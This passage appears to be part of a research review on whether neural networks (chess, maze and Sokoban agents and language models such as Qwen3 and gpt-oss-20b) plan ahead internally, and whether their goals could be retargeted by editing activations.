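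A probe could also identify the player's following move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers found a single connection that often carried information from that later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, cutting this connection would have lowered a 50 percent chance of the correct move to 18 percent or less.

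Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they traced only one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. That is closer to search, though how far the network looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

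Even a working search may not determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, preferences picked up in training, can override look-ahead in a chess network. Retargeting the network would then require changing those preferences as well as the look-ahead.

### Planned words and remembered goals

The best-known evidence in language models comes from rhyme. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about a man grabbing a carrot, and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that the model represented "rabbit" before writing the second line. Changing that representation changed the last word and the words leading up to it. This meets all three requirements, but only for a one-word target in a one-line task.

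Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They count a word as planned only if the model's internal representation of it causes the model to produce that word later and also shapes the text before it. The 14-billion-weight model met both conditions in a simple case. When it completed a sentence about someone who handles financial records, features for "accountant" helped it choose "an" over "a".

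Steering worked less well with couplets. When the researchers steered the larger models toward a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40 percent of the time. The earlier part of the line also changed, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach. The target rhyme therefore affected the last word, but there was little evidence that the models prepared for it earlier in the line.

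Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can be misleading. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe could detect the second line's rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then patched in the line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of Gemma 3 27B's answers but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead. The 63 percent is a rough estimate because the main patching test used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between the models was large.

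In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a grid to a goal square. Probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map of the grid, with the positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. After the model reasoned in writing, its activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move.

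When the agent needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of trials, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Like the maze network's tendency to head for the corner, this suggests that something besides a target guides the agent. The probes also can't show that the agent used the goal location they detected, as the results with Qwen and Llama make clear.

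### Changing a plan and changing a goal

Most of these experiments changed something that served a goal without changing the goal itself. The last column of this table gives a possible test of whether each system could take on a different goal.

| System | What researchers changed | What stayed the same | A harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Apparent position of the cheese | Attraction to cheese and the corner | Seek an object that never earned a reward |
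| Sokoban network | Route of the agent or a box | Putting boxes on targets | Push every box into a corner |
| Chess network | Information about a later move | Trying to win | Keep as many pawns as possible |
| Language model writing a couplet | The rhyme | Completing the couplet | Promote one company in everything it writes |

Each of the three game networks was trained for a single task, so training probably never favored a replaceable goal. Failing to find such a goal in them is therefore weak evidence that general agents lack one.

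Language models are a fairer test because they learn many tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen3 models used different mechanisms to plan for different tasks, which they describe as piecemeal abilities rather than one unified mechanism. If larger models work the same way, a developer would have many small planners to retarget, and changing one might not affect the others.

Larger models may not work the same way, though. Planning improved with size in the Qwen3 family, and today's leading models are far more capable than those in these experiments. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning could encourage planning, because a model that learns from its own output has to deal with the results of planning badly. And a model that reasons in writing can put part of its plan in the text, so no single set of activations would contain the whole plan.

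People redirect language models with prompts, adapters and steering vectors without knowing whether the models contain a search. Their success doesn't show that a model has a central goal, because an edit can shift its behavior by affecting many habits at once. An attacker doesn't need to know whether the edit changed a central goal or many habits as long as the model does what they want, but a developer who hopes to align an AI by retargeting its search does, because any habits or goals the edit missed could still guide the AI in untested situations. In the maze, the edit became less reliable the farther the chosen square was from the network's usual route.
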